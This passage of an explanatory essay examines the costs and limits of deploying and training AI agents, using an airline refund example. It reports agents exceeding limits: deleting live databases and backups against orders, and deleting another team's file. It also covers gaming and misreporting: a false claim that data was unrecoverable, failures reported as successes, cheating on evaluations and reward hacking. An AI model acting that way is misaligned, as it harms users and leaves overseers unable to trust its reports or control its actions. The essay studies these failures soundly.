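This is why engineers in aviation and nuclear power assess how often a failure happens separately from how bad it is. According to Rabanser and colleagues, these engineers may prefer a part that often fails harmlessly to one that rarely fails but does so catastrophically. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues likewise left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the worst cases.

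But their separate harm score still understates differences in severity. It gives a severe violation four times the weight of a minor one (1 versus 0.25), while in the example above the severe one costs about 400 times as much. An airline would do better to use its own cost figures.

The two quantities also have different remedies. A better model makes errors less frequent. Limiting the cost of any single error to $500 would reduce the second agent's average from $100 to about $25, even if the agent became no more accurate.

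### Errors that nobody can undo

The cost of an error depends largely on whether someone can reverse it. Suppose the airline can undo a wrong change for $20 while the old seat is still free, but has to pay $400 once someone else buys it. If the airline catches nine errors in ten in time, the average loss per error is $58. If it catches only half, the average is $210. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time and automation saves $5 per change, automation pays in the first case but not in the second, even though the agent is equally accurate in both.

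A well-known error in July 2025 cost little, but it nearly cost a lot. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database during a "code freeze", when nobody is supposed to change anything. SaaStr says the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. But Replit's software had no way to enforce a freeze, and the app's test and live versions shared one database.

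The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway, and it worked. He lost time and much of his confidence in the tool, and publicly asked how anyone could use it for real work if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database". If he had believed the agent, he would have lost the data even though the deletion was reversible.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. The company separated test databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring data, and gave the agent access to the instructions for using them. It also began work on a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but can't change anything. SaaStr welcomed most of this but noted that a planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze. In its current documentation, Replit describes a separate live database for each published app.

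A similar mistake in April 2026 did more damage because the agent also deleted the backups. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, wrote that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single call to its hosting provider. ITPro quotes Crane as saying that this took nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database — Then Apologized* adds that rental firms temporarily lost access to customer records and bookings, so the error also affected businesses and customers who had not chosen to use the agent.

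### A $441,000 gift

Neither of those incidents has a reliable cost estimate, but one from February 2026 has a rough one. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given an agent called Lobstar Wilde a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet with $50,000. Strangers created a digital token in the agent's name and sent the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began giving small amounts of the token to people who asked for money.

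In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (pashpashpash) explains that the agent's session crashed because the name of one tool call exceeded the 200-character limit. Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent learned from them that it gave tokens away, but not that it already owned about 52 million. When someone asked for roughly $320, the agent bought about $300 worth of tokens, checked its balance afterwards, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase, and sent all of it.

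The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the transfer at $441,000 and notes that such transactions are irreversible. The real loss was probably smaller. SolanaFloor reports that the recipient sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000, likely because there were too few buyers for so large a sale, and Pash might not have got much more. Pash says that publicity about the mistake generated trading fees, which helped bring the wallet to over $300,000.

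Even $40,000 is more than a hundred times what the agent meant to give. If an agent saved its owner $5 on each errand, it would need 8,000 successful errands to make up for one such error. The loss was limited only by what the wallet held, not by the size of the request. The agent had already made several gifts without trouble.

### One mistake, thousands of times

So far, each error has affected one request, but an agent can make the same error on every request of a certain kind. Suppose an airline has 500 clerks who each handle 20 fare changes a week. A clerk who misreads a rule that applies to every fare change makes 20 errors a week, which cost $4,000 at $200 each. If one agent handles all 10,000 changes and misreads the same rule, the errors cost $2 million a week.

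Clerks can also share a mistake, for instance if they all work from the same faulty memo. But 500 people are unlikely to misread it in the same way, and some will ask about it.

Even a weak tendency for errors to occur together makes the total much harder to predict. If the agent handles n requests, and the outcomes of any two have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the number of errors (its typical distance from the average) is

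√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

At a 5% error rate, 10,000 requests produce 500 errors on average. The standard deviation is about 22 if the errors are independent, but about 219 if the correlation between any two is only 0.01. An airline that budgeted for 550 errors would almost always stay within budget in the first case and would often exceed it in the second.

This complicates the advantage of the steady agent, which always fails on the same tasks. Until the airline knows which tasks those are, the agent can repeat one misreading thousands of times. But staff can spot the pattern in a repeated error, and a single correction can stop it. The cost then depends mainly on how many cases go through before anyone notices.

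On 2 March 2026, Amazon shoppers saw wrong delivery times as they added items to their carts. Business Insider's *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* reports nearly 120,000 lost orders and about 1.6 million website errors. Some of those shoppers presumably ordered later. An internal review named Amazon's AI tool Q as one of the main contributors. Amazon disputes much of the reporting on its outages that month. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, quotes the company as saying that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

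An error can also spread when agents use each other's output. According to the Princeton University letter, all the other agents can come to rely on one agent's mistake, and the resulting failures are hard to trace to their source.

Insurers worry about the same thing on a larger scale. Insurance works best when losses are independent, because the many customers who have a good year then pay for the few who have a bad one. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* (2026) describes how one shared model could cause losses at many companies at once. For example, an airline, a hotel chain and a bank that use the same model could all have large losses in the same year.

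### How often do agents do something irreversible?

The best data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

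These figures are reassuring about the typical call but less useful to an airline than they seem. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version, while customer service made up no more than a few per cent. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which support agents do routinely. The figures also count calls rather than tasks. If the irreversible calls were spread evenly, about 15% of tasks with 20 calls would include at least one. They probably cluster in certain jobs, so many agents would never make one and others would make them constantly.

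Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons, and it could not see what happened after a call. It found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. The averages also have the weakness described earlier. Claude gave autonomous cryptocurrency trading a mean risk of 2.2 out of 10, and Pash's agent emptied its wallet days after the study was published.

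Incident counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents complete without incident. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, reviewed 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 that mattered to businesses. In 188 of those, an AI system did harm without any attacker. Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, which sells data security and so has a commercial interest in such findings.

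Insurance claims, which should be a better guide to what errors cost, are also incomplete. *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports the insurer's view that confirmed AI claims understate the exposure because many losses turn up under cyber, liability and directors' policies. For now, to estimate L realistically, an airline has to rely largely on its own refunds and complaints.

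## Why can't agents simply learn by trial and error on the job?

An airline that tracks its agent's refunds and complaints could feed those records back into training, so that the agent improved as it worked, the way people learn most jobs. But the agent would have to make some of the mistakes before it could learn from them, and the airline never hears about many of them.

### Why an agent has to use the worse procedure sometimes

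Suppose an agent can work out a refund in two ways. Procedure A calculates the amount from the fare rules, and procedure B copies it from the original quote. A is wrong 5% of the time and B 8% of the time, but nobody knows this yet. The agent tries each procedure ten times and, by bad luck, A is wrong once and B is never wrong.

If the agent now always uses the procedure with the better record, it will choose B. B's recorded error rate will settle near 8%, while A's will stay at 10% because the agent has stopped using it. The agent will never go back to A unless a run of errors pushes B's recorded rate above 10%. A misleading start like this, with at least one error for A and none for B, happens about one time in six.

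The agent can avoid this trap only by continuing to try the procedure that looks worse, which is called exploration. Exploration costs money when that procedure really is worse, as it often is. Researchers call this cost regret. It is the agent's total loss minus what it would have lost by using the better procedure from the start. If an error costs $200, each use of B adds an average of $6 in regret. If the airline wants 95% confidence in its conclusion and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it needs about 1,060 uses of each procedure, which adds up to roughly $6,400 in regret.

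Good learning algorithms explore less as they gather evidence. Their total regret grows more and more slowly, so the average per request approaches zero. For example, if total regret were $10 times the square root of the number of requests, it would be $1,000 after 10,000 requests, or ten cents each. After a million requests it would be $10,000, or one cent each, which an airline could easily afford.

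### When the agent can't recover from a mistake

A low average is reassuring only if the agent can recover from each mistake and carry on. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that nearly all of learning theory assumes, in some form, that it can. The standard theory of online learning (learning while doing the task) assumes that an agent's actions have no lasting effect on its surroundings. Reinforcement learning theory allows lasting effects, but usually assumes either that no action is irreversible or that the agent starts afresh with each attempt.

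Under those assumptions, trying everything is a reasonable way to learn. But suppose the airline's agent has a command that merges two customer profiles and permanently erases one of them. An algorithm that has to try every command will try this one too, and the erased profile can't be recovered, even if the algorithm's average regret over the next million requests is low. Plaut and colleagues write that an untried action could "lead to paradise or disaster", and an agent that learns only by trying can't predict which.

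They therefore study an agent that can also ask for help. By "catastrophe" they mean any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle. At each step the agent sees a new case and either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

where μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t if none has happened before, and T is the number of steps. This is much stricter than an average, because small risks add up over many steps in the same way as small error rates.

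Regret in this setting is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. As the number of steps grows, both regret and the share of steps at which the agent asks for help should approach zero. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes the probabilities, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor's answers carry over to similar cases, which they call local generalisation. If the agent reuses the mentor's answer from another case, the added risk is at most a fixed multiple of the difference between the two cases.

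Even with this assumption, their first result is negative. For any algorithm that asks for help at a shrinking share of steps, there are situations where the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the agent knows in advance which cases it will face.

The proof uses a world with more kinds of cases than the agent can ask about. Suppose an agent handles a million cases of 10,000 equally common kinds. Each kind has one right action out of two, and knowing the answer for one kind reveals nothing about the others. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it won't know the right action for at least 9,000 kinds. It will have to guess in about 900,000 cases and will be wrong in about 450,000. Even if each wrong guess has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is about 1 in 77,000.

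### What a mentor makes possible

In that example, the mentor's answers follow no pattern that the agent could learn. Plaut and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for mentors whose behaviour follows a learnable pattern. Roughly, an agent that could learn the pattern in a world without catastrophes can also learn it where catastrophes are possible, provided it can ask for help. Its regret and the rate at which it asks for help then both approach zero.

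The algorithm keeps a weighted list of rules that the mentor might be following. Occasionally, at random, it asks the mentor for help and lowers the weight of every rule that predicted the wrong answer. Before acting on its own, it looks for an earlier case in which the mentor chose the same action, and asks for help if none is similar enough to the current one. The weighted list keeps mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar cases limits the risk from each mistake.

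The agent may need help for a very long time, however. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit that Plaut and colleagues prove on the share of cases needing a question shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(4n + 2)),

where n is the number of features that describe a case. With one feature, the share after a million cases is 10%. With ten, it is 72%, and halving it would take more than four trillion times as many cases. These are worst-case figures, and a real agent might do far better. But they give an airline no help in predicting when its clerks could stop answering questions.

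The result also requires a good mentor, because the agent only learns to be about as safe as the mentor. A careless mentor makes the guarantee nearly worthless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that where nobody can act safely almost all the time, it may be better not to use an agent at all. The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts and follow the same policy throughout. These conditions can be hard to meet at an airline, where a clerk may take ten minutes to reply to a passenger's chat and fare rules change.

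Local generalisation can also fail. Suppose a passenger may cancel for a full refund within 24 hours of buying a ticket. Bookings made 23 hours 59 minutes ago and 24 hours 1 minute ago look nearly identical but require different answers, and a wrong answer does as much harm near the deadline as far from it. Plaut and colleagues allow any description of the cases that satisfies their condition, so an airline could use one that puts these two bookings far apart, but only if it knows that the deadline matters.

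Their theorem is also only about avoiding catastrophe, while an airline wants its agent to save money too. They left open whether an agent could both avoid catastrophe and get good results, while asking few questions, in a single unbroken run where some actions are irreversible.

### How many tasks it takes to know

Most refund errors cost money but do no irreparable harm, so the ordinary guarantees can still apply, and the obstacles are mostly practical. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine, including limited data, safety rules, delayed results and conflicting goals. Unlike a simulation, a real system often has no spare copy to practise on, so the agent has to perform acceptably while it learns. This limits how much it can explore, so its data cover only a small part of what could happen.

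*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) later defined the challenges mathematically and measured how they affect learning algorithms in simulated control tasks. Both papers predate agents built on large language models, which can read a fare rule instead of discovering it by trial and error. That is a big advantage, but it doesn't reduce the number of tasks an airline needs in order to check that its agent is safe, or that a change has made it better.

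Suppose the airline wants to show with 95% confidence that severe errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no severe errors in N tasks would be

(1 − 1/10,000)^N.

Suppose an airline requires an agent to make at most one severe error per 10,000 tasks. An agent exactly at that limit has a 5% chance of completing about 30,000 tasks without a severe error, so the airline needs that many error-free tasks to be 95% confident that its agent meets the requirement. If one severe error occurs, the total rises to about 47,000. Even an agent with a true rate of 1 in 30,000, three times as safe as required, has only a 37% chance of completing the first 30,000 without one.

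If the airline changes the model, the count starts again, because the earlier tasks tested a different agent. A small update may leave most behaviour unchanged, but the airline could reuse some of the old evidence only if it knew how much the update could affect rare, severe errors, which it lacked the data to measure even before the update. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a week and learns from them every week would never complete the count with a single version.

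It also takes many tasks to detect a modest improvement. Suppose the old version errs on 1.0% of requests and the new one on 0.8%. For 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of tasks for each version is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.008 × 0.992) / 0.002²,

or about 35,000. The two versions together would make roughly 630 errors along the way, costing $126,000 at $200 each.

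| What the airline wants to establish | Live tasks needed | At 200 a week | At 10,000 a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe errors are rarer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000, all without a severe error | 15 weeks | 2 days |
| Severe errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000, all without a severe error | Nearly 3 years | 3 weeks |
| The new version errs 0.5% of the time, not 1.0% | About 9,300 across both versions | 47 weeks | About a week |
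| The new version errs 0.8% of the time, not 1.0% | About 70,000 across both versions | Nearly 7 years | 7 weeks |

The $126,000 overstates the cost of the comparison, because the better version would still have made 560 errors if it had handled all 70,000 requests. The regret is the cost of the other 70 errors, which is $14,000. For a large airline, the time the comparison takes matters more than the money.

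That time adds up over many small improvements. To bring its error rate from 1% to about 0.1%, an agent needs about ten successive cuts of a fifth. Each comparison takes more tasks than the last because errors become rarer. Even if every new version is better, all ten comparisons need about 2.3 million tasks, which takes four and a half years at 10,000 tasks a week. Larger improvements are much quicker to confirm, as the table shows.

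An agent can also improve without anyone confirming it, since many small, noisy adjustments during training can add up to progress. But an airline that relies on this won't know whether last week's update helped or introduced a rare, expensive mistake.

### What live feedback leaves out

These figures assume that the airline finds out about every error, but it may find out late or never. If an agent cancels the wrong half of a return trip, the passenger may discover this at the airport a month later. An agent that updates weekly will have changed four times by then. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention online advertising and drug treatment, where results can take months. Programmers, by contrast, often accept or reject a suggestion within seconds, which helps the coding tool Cursor train on its users' reactions.

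Many passengers give no feedback, and those who do aren't a random sample. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 refunds and gets 100 wrong, half too small and half too large. If 60% of the underpaid passengers complain but only 2% of the overpaid ones do, the airline receives 30 complaints about small refunds and one about a large refund.

Suppose the airline trains its agent to reduce complaints. The agent could make all 100 errors in the passengers' favour, and complaints would fall from 31 to two while the number of wrong refunds stayed the same. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward signal without doing what it was meant to measure. Passengers also complain when an agent correctly refuses a refund, so training on complaints would push the agent to break the airline's policy.

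Staff could check a random sample of cases instead, which would remove this bias. But if each check cost $5, checking all 70,000 cases in the comparison between 1.0% and 0.8% would cost $350,000. The improvement saves 40 cents per request, so the airline would need 875,000 requests to recover that cost.

Even a careful check can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the agent refuses to waive a fee and the passenger never flies with the airline again. She might have stayed if the agent had waived it, or she might have left anyway because she was moving abroad. If the agent waives the fee, the airline never learns whether she would have paid it.

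It is also hard to know which part of a conversation caused the result, since nobody can rerun a live request. If a passenger gives a poor rating after 20 tool calls, the cause could be the price, the wait, one badly worded message, or something the agent can't observe, such as a bad day at work. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that systems serving people can't observe their users' mental states.

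Conditions also change. Complaints might fall in January because the airline updated its agent or because the Christmas rush ended. The airline can tell these causes apart by running the old and new versions at the same time, but then it needs the tens of thousands of tasks in the table.

### When agents report failures as successes

The quickest and cheapest feedback comes from the agent itself, which can report at the end of each task whether it succeeded, but these reports aren't always true. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, says that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

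In the airline's case, an agent might fail to open the fare rules, guess the refund and report that it had completed the request, which the airline would then record as a success. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of requests and reports half of those failures as successes. The airline sees an error rate of 0.5%. If a later version reports four-fifths of its failures as successes, the visible error rate drops to 0.2%, though the agent still fails on 1% of requests. If the airline used these reports as the reward signal, training would encourage the agent to report more of its failures as successes.

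The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures a broader kind of cheating. Gray Swan tests agents on ordinary tasks and publishes the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). For example, one agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

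Cheating rates differ widely between models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, according to Gray Swan. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An airline can therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing its model carefully. Even so, the lowest of these cheating rates, 0.8%, is four times the difference between error rates of 1.0% and 0.8%. If an airline's agent hid failures that often, a comparison of two versions with those error rates could easily favour the wrong one.

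The 25 scenarios cover only a small range of work, and not all cheating involves a false report, so an airline's real rate could be higher or lower. But other tests have also found widespread cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The institute warns that a model can appear to complete a difficult task when it has exploited the task or its environment. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Asking an agent to check its own report is therefore a weak safeguard.

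Training on faulty feedback may also affect an agent's behavior beyond the task at hand. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

A program can check some of what an agent reports, such as whether a refund went through, but it is harder to check automatically whether the agent correctly explained a passenger's options before she chose the refund.

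### Learning from what clerks did

An airline may have years of records of how its clerks handled requests, and an agent can learn from these without putting any new passenger at risk. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe training a first version on records of the existing system, letting it work for a while, and then training the next version on the records this produces. The first version has to be reasonably good, since the owners of a system usually won't let an agent control it otherwise.

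The airline would also like to predict how well a new agent will do before it meets a passenger. Estimating this from records of somebody else's decisions is called off-policy evaluation, where a policy is a way of choosing actions. The simplest method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded decisions that the new agent would make more often than the clerks did. Each decision has the weight

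(chance that the new agent makes this decision) / (chance that the clerks made it).

Suppose clerks waived the change fee for 100 of 1,000 bereaved passengers. Over the next year, the airline earned an average of $40 from each passenger whose fee it waived and $10 from each of the others, for an overall average of $13. A new agent would waive the fee half the time instead of a tenth, so each waiver in the records gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each refusal gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The weighted average is $25, an estimate of what the airline would earn per passenger with the new agent and almost twice what it earned with the clerks.

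This estimate is useful and harms nobody, but it could be badly wrong. The clerks may have waived fees mainly for frequent flyers, who would have spent more anyway. The airline can adjust for this if its records include each passenger's flying history, but not if the clerks relied on something unrecorded, such as how loyal a passenger sounded on the phone.

The estimate also becomes less certain as the new agent's choices differ more from the clerks'. In a task with several steps, the weights for each step are multiplied together. If the new agent is 1.5 times as likely as the clerks to make each of 20 choices in a conversation, that conversation gets a weight of about 3,300, so a few unusual cases can determine the whole result.

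The method fails for any action the clerks never took. If no clerk ever offered a bereaved passenger a free seat on the next flight, the bottom of the fraction is zero, and there are no results to weight. The airline could instead build a statistical model that predicts how passengers would respond, which researchers call the direct method. Other techniques combine the two approaches and often give better estimates. But any prediction about an untried action rests on assumptions about how similar it is to actions that people have tried. The airline can test those assumptions only by exploring, which means making the offer to somebody.

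Records are a poor guide to rare disasters. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that a system's records are likely to contain very few violations of safety rules. Careful clerks leave few examples of the consequences of carelessness, so an agent could learn from thousands of good decisions without learning which departures from them are dangerous.

### Knowledge that is hard to share

A small airline could collect evidence much faster by pooling its data with other airlines. With 200 requests a week, it would need nearly three years to complete 30,000 tasks. Fifty airlines of that size using the same agent would need three weeks. But their records contain names, payment details and sometimes the reason for a trip, such as a funeral or a hospital appointment. Removing personal details protects passengers but can remove evidence the agent needs. If the airline deletes the mention of a funeral,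 the agent can't learn why the clerk waived the fee.

The airlines' practices also vary, so an agent's clean record at 49 of them is weaker evidence of how it will perform at a fiftieth that handles missed connections differently.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that the people who run a system often take its safety rules for granted and never write them down. For example, every airline clerk may know not to move a small child to a different flight from her parents, even though the booking software allows it. The airline's records would contain no case of a clerk doing this, so an agent that learned only from those records couldn't tell whether clerks avoided it or had just never needed to do it. The agent could find out by asking a clerk, but learning by trial and error could mean separating a real family.

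## Can practice in simulation replace live experience?

An agent can make mistakes in simulation without hurting anyone, but what it learns depends on what the developers put into the simulation. In a simulated airline, for example, an agent might put a small child on a different flight from her parents. Training can make it less likely to do so again only if the developers knew that clerks keep families together and wrote a scoring program that checks for it.

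### How an agent practises

Practice in simulation uses much the same setup as the τ-bench tests, with a copy of the company's systems, a simulated user (a language model that plays the customer) and a grading program. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe a detailed version in *CARE*, built at Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. They use it only for testing and train their agents on live conversations, but practice in simulation needs the same parts.

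In one simulated case, the records show that an order was delivered, but the customer insists that nothing arrived. The customer can't see the records, and the agent sees only what it looks up. Neither can see the grading criteria. Without these limits, the simulated customer might give the answer away, and the agent would pass without investigating.

An airline could build a similar case. Suppose a passenger wants $180 back because, she writes, the airline cancelled her flight to Lisbon. According to the records, the flight left without her. One attempt would go like this:

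1. The simulator loads a fresh copy of the booking records. It gives the simulated passenger her goal, the facts she knows, and a reaction to use if the agent tells her that the flight left.
2. The passenger asks for her money, and the agent looks up the booking and the fare rules. The records change only when the agent makes a valid tool call, so a message saying "I have refunded you" refunds nothing.
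3. The agent explains what it found, and the passenger disputes it. If the airline would need three days to review the case, the simulator moves its clock forward by three days.
4. When the conversation ends, the grader checks whether the agent took the required steps, broke any rules, and left the right amount on the passenger's card.

The developers can repeat this a thousand times and train the agent on the results.

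Simulation also removes most of the wait for live evidence. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 simulated conversations at Nubank, a digital bank, take less than ten minutes on average. At that speed, 30,000 conversations would take about two days, while an airline agent that handles 200 live requests a week would need nearly three years. Developers can also choose the cases, so the agent can practise a problem that affects one passenger in 10,000 as often as a simple change of seat.

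### Why programming has advanced fastest

Programming suits practice in simulation better than almost any other job because the simulation can be a nearly exact copy of the real setting. The code an agent changes on a test machine is the same code that will run later. Tests, small programs that check whether other programs work, often return results within seconds or minutes. If a change turns out badly, a programmer can usually restore the previous version.

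Many programming tasks also depend little on how the user behaves. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained chat assistants with different simulated users and tested the assistants on requests from real conversations. A more realistic simulated user helped most in creative writing, where the assistant met 12.9 percentage points more of the graders' criteria. It made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. The researchers suggest that those tasks tend to have a correct answer, so the result depends mainly on the assistant's ability to find it.

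Even programming has a simulation gap, which is the difference between how an agent performs in simulation and how it performs with real people and systems. Tests miss bugs, agents sometimes tamper with the tests, and a live database can be much harder to restore than code, as PocketOS discovered. Despite programming's advantages for practice in simulation, Cursor still trains on its users' reactions.

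A homeowner files an insurance claim for $8,000 after a pipe bursts. The right payment depends on the condition of the floor before the leak, the wording of her policy, and whether she is telling the truth. Two experienced adjusters may disagree, and a court may overrule both a year later. A simulator can grade the agent's decision immediately only because its developers have already decided the right payment.

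The disputed refund has the same problem. In simulation, the agent can learn to check the records before it replies, but it can't learn how often passengers lie or records are wrong, because the developers chose those rates. Suppose each claim is for $100, and an investigation costs $10 and exposes every false claim. If 5% of claims are false, paying everyone loses an average of $5 per claim, which is less than investigating would cost. If 20% are false, paying everyone loses $20. An agent that practised with the 5% rate would learn to pay without investigating, and if the real rate were 20%, it would lose $10 more per claim than if it investigated. Unlike simulated passengers, real ones might then tell each other that the agent pays without investigating, and the rate of false claims might rise.

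### How simulated customers differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 original τ-bench tasks, the airline and shop requests described earlier, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

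The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated people, succeeding 77.8% of the time with the most favourable one. It therefore failed 36.4% of the time with people but only 22.2% with that model, so an airline that based its budget on the simulated figure would face 64% more errors than it expected.

The simulated customers made the agent's job easier in several ways. They gave more information at the start, and they rarely got angry. GPT-4o's habits were typical:

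| Share of the customer's messages that… | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| contain three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one airline task, the agent couldn't find the right trip. The person playing the customer bluntly repeated that the agent had the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised for not knowing the number and asked the agent to add three bags to the reservation it had found. An agent that practises with simulated customers who act like this gets little experience of recovering from its own mistakes.

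Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into a realism score out of 100. For each habit, they calculated

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100,

where M is the model's rate and H is the rate among people. GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores about 48. The overall score is the average of six parts. Four cover the customer's behaviour, one compares the agent's success rates, and one compares the models' ratings of the agent with people's ratings. The most realistic model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Models that were more capable in general weren't reliably more realistic.

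The participants also judged whether the agent had completed each task, and they often disagreed with the automatic grader. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. The participants weren't always right, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids. The original tasks also had faulty answer keys. But participants rated the agent's efficiency, manner and overall performance nearly the same whether the grader passed or failed it, so training an agent to raise this grade might not help customers much.

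A language model that replaced the grader would have its own bias. GPT-5.1 overestimated the agent's overall performance by 18% of the rating scale, although it was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the task was complete.

All of this comes from people playing a part, with no trip or money at stake. A stranded passenger might be much angrier, or might try harder to understand what the agent needs. The participants were also mostly English speakers, with 89% using it as their main language.

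### Which customers the simulation represents

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent, GPT-4o, handled customer requests in the τ-bench shop. They first ran all 115 shop tasks with different models playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

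The results depended even more on which people took part. On 18 selected tasks, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of its conversations with White American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. The overall difference between dialects remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. They found no significant differences between countries.

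A simulation can predict an agent's average success rate fairly well and still be far off on particular groups of tasks. The researchers picked three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how often the agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user. The average simulated success rate was therefore 50% by design, fairly close to the 45.2% that the agent achieved with Americans. Yet the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on the tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Selection probably explains part of the first difference, because an agent can fail five times in a row through bad luck and do better later. It doesn't explain the second, although that result comes from only three tasks.

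Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who was at fault. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers, but only about 24% of those with people. In most of the other failures with people, the customer misunderstood something or left out part of the request. Some of that confusion came from the study itself, because participants were following someone else's instructions, whereas real customers know what they ordered. Still, service agents deal with confused customers every day, and simulated customers give them less practice at doing so.

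### Making simulated customers more realistic

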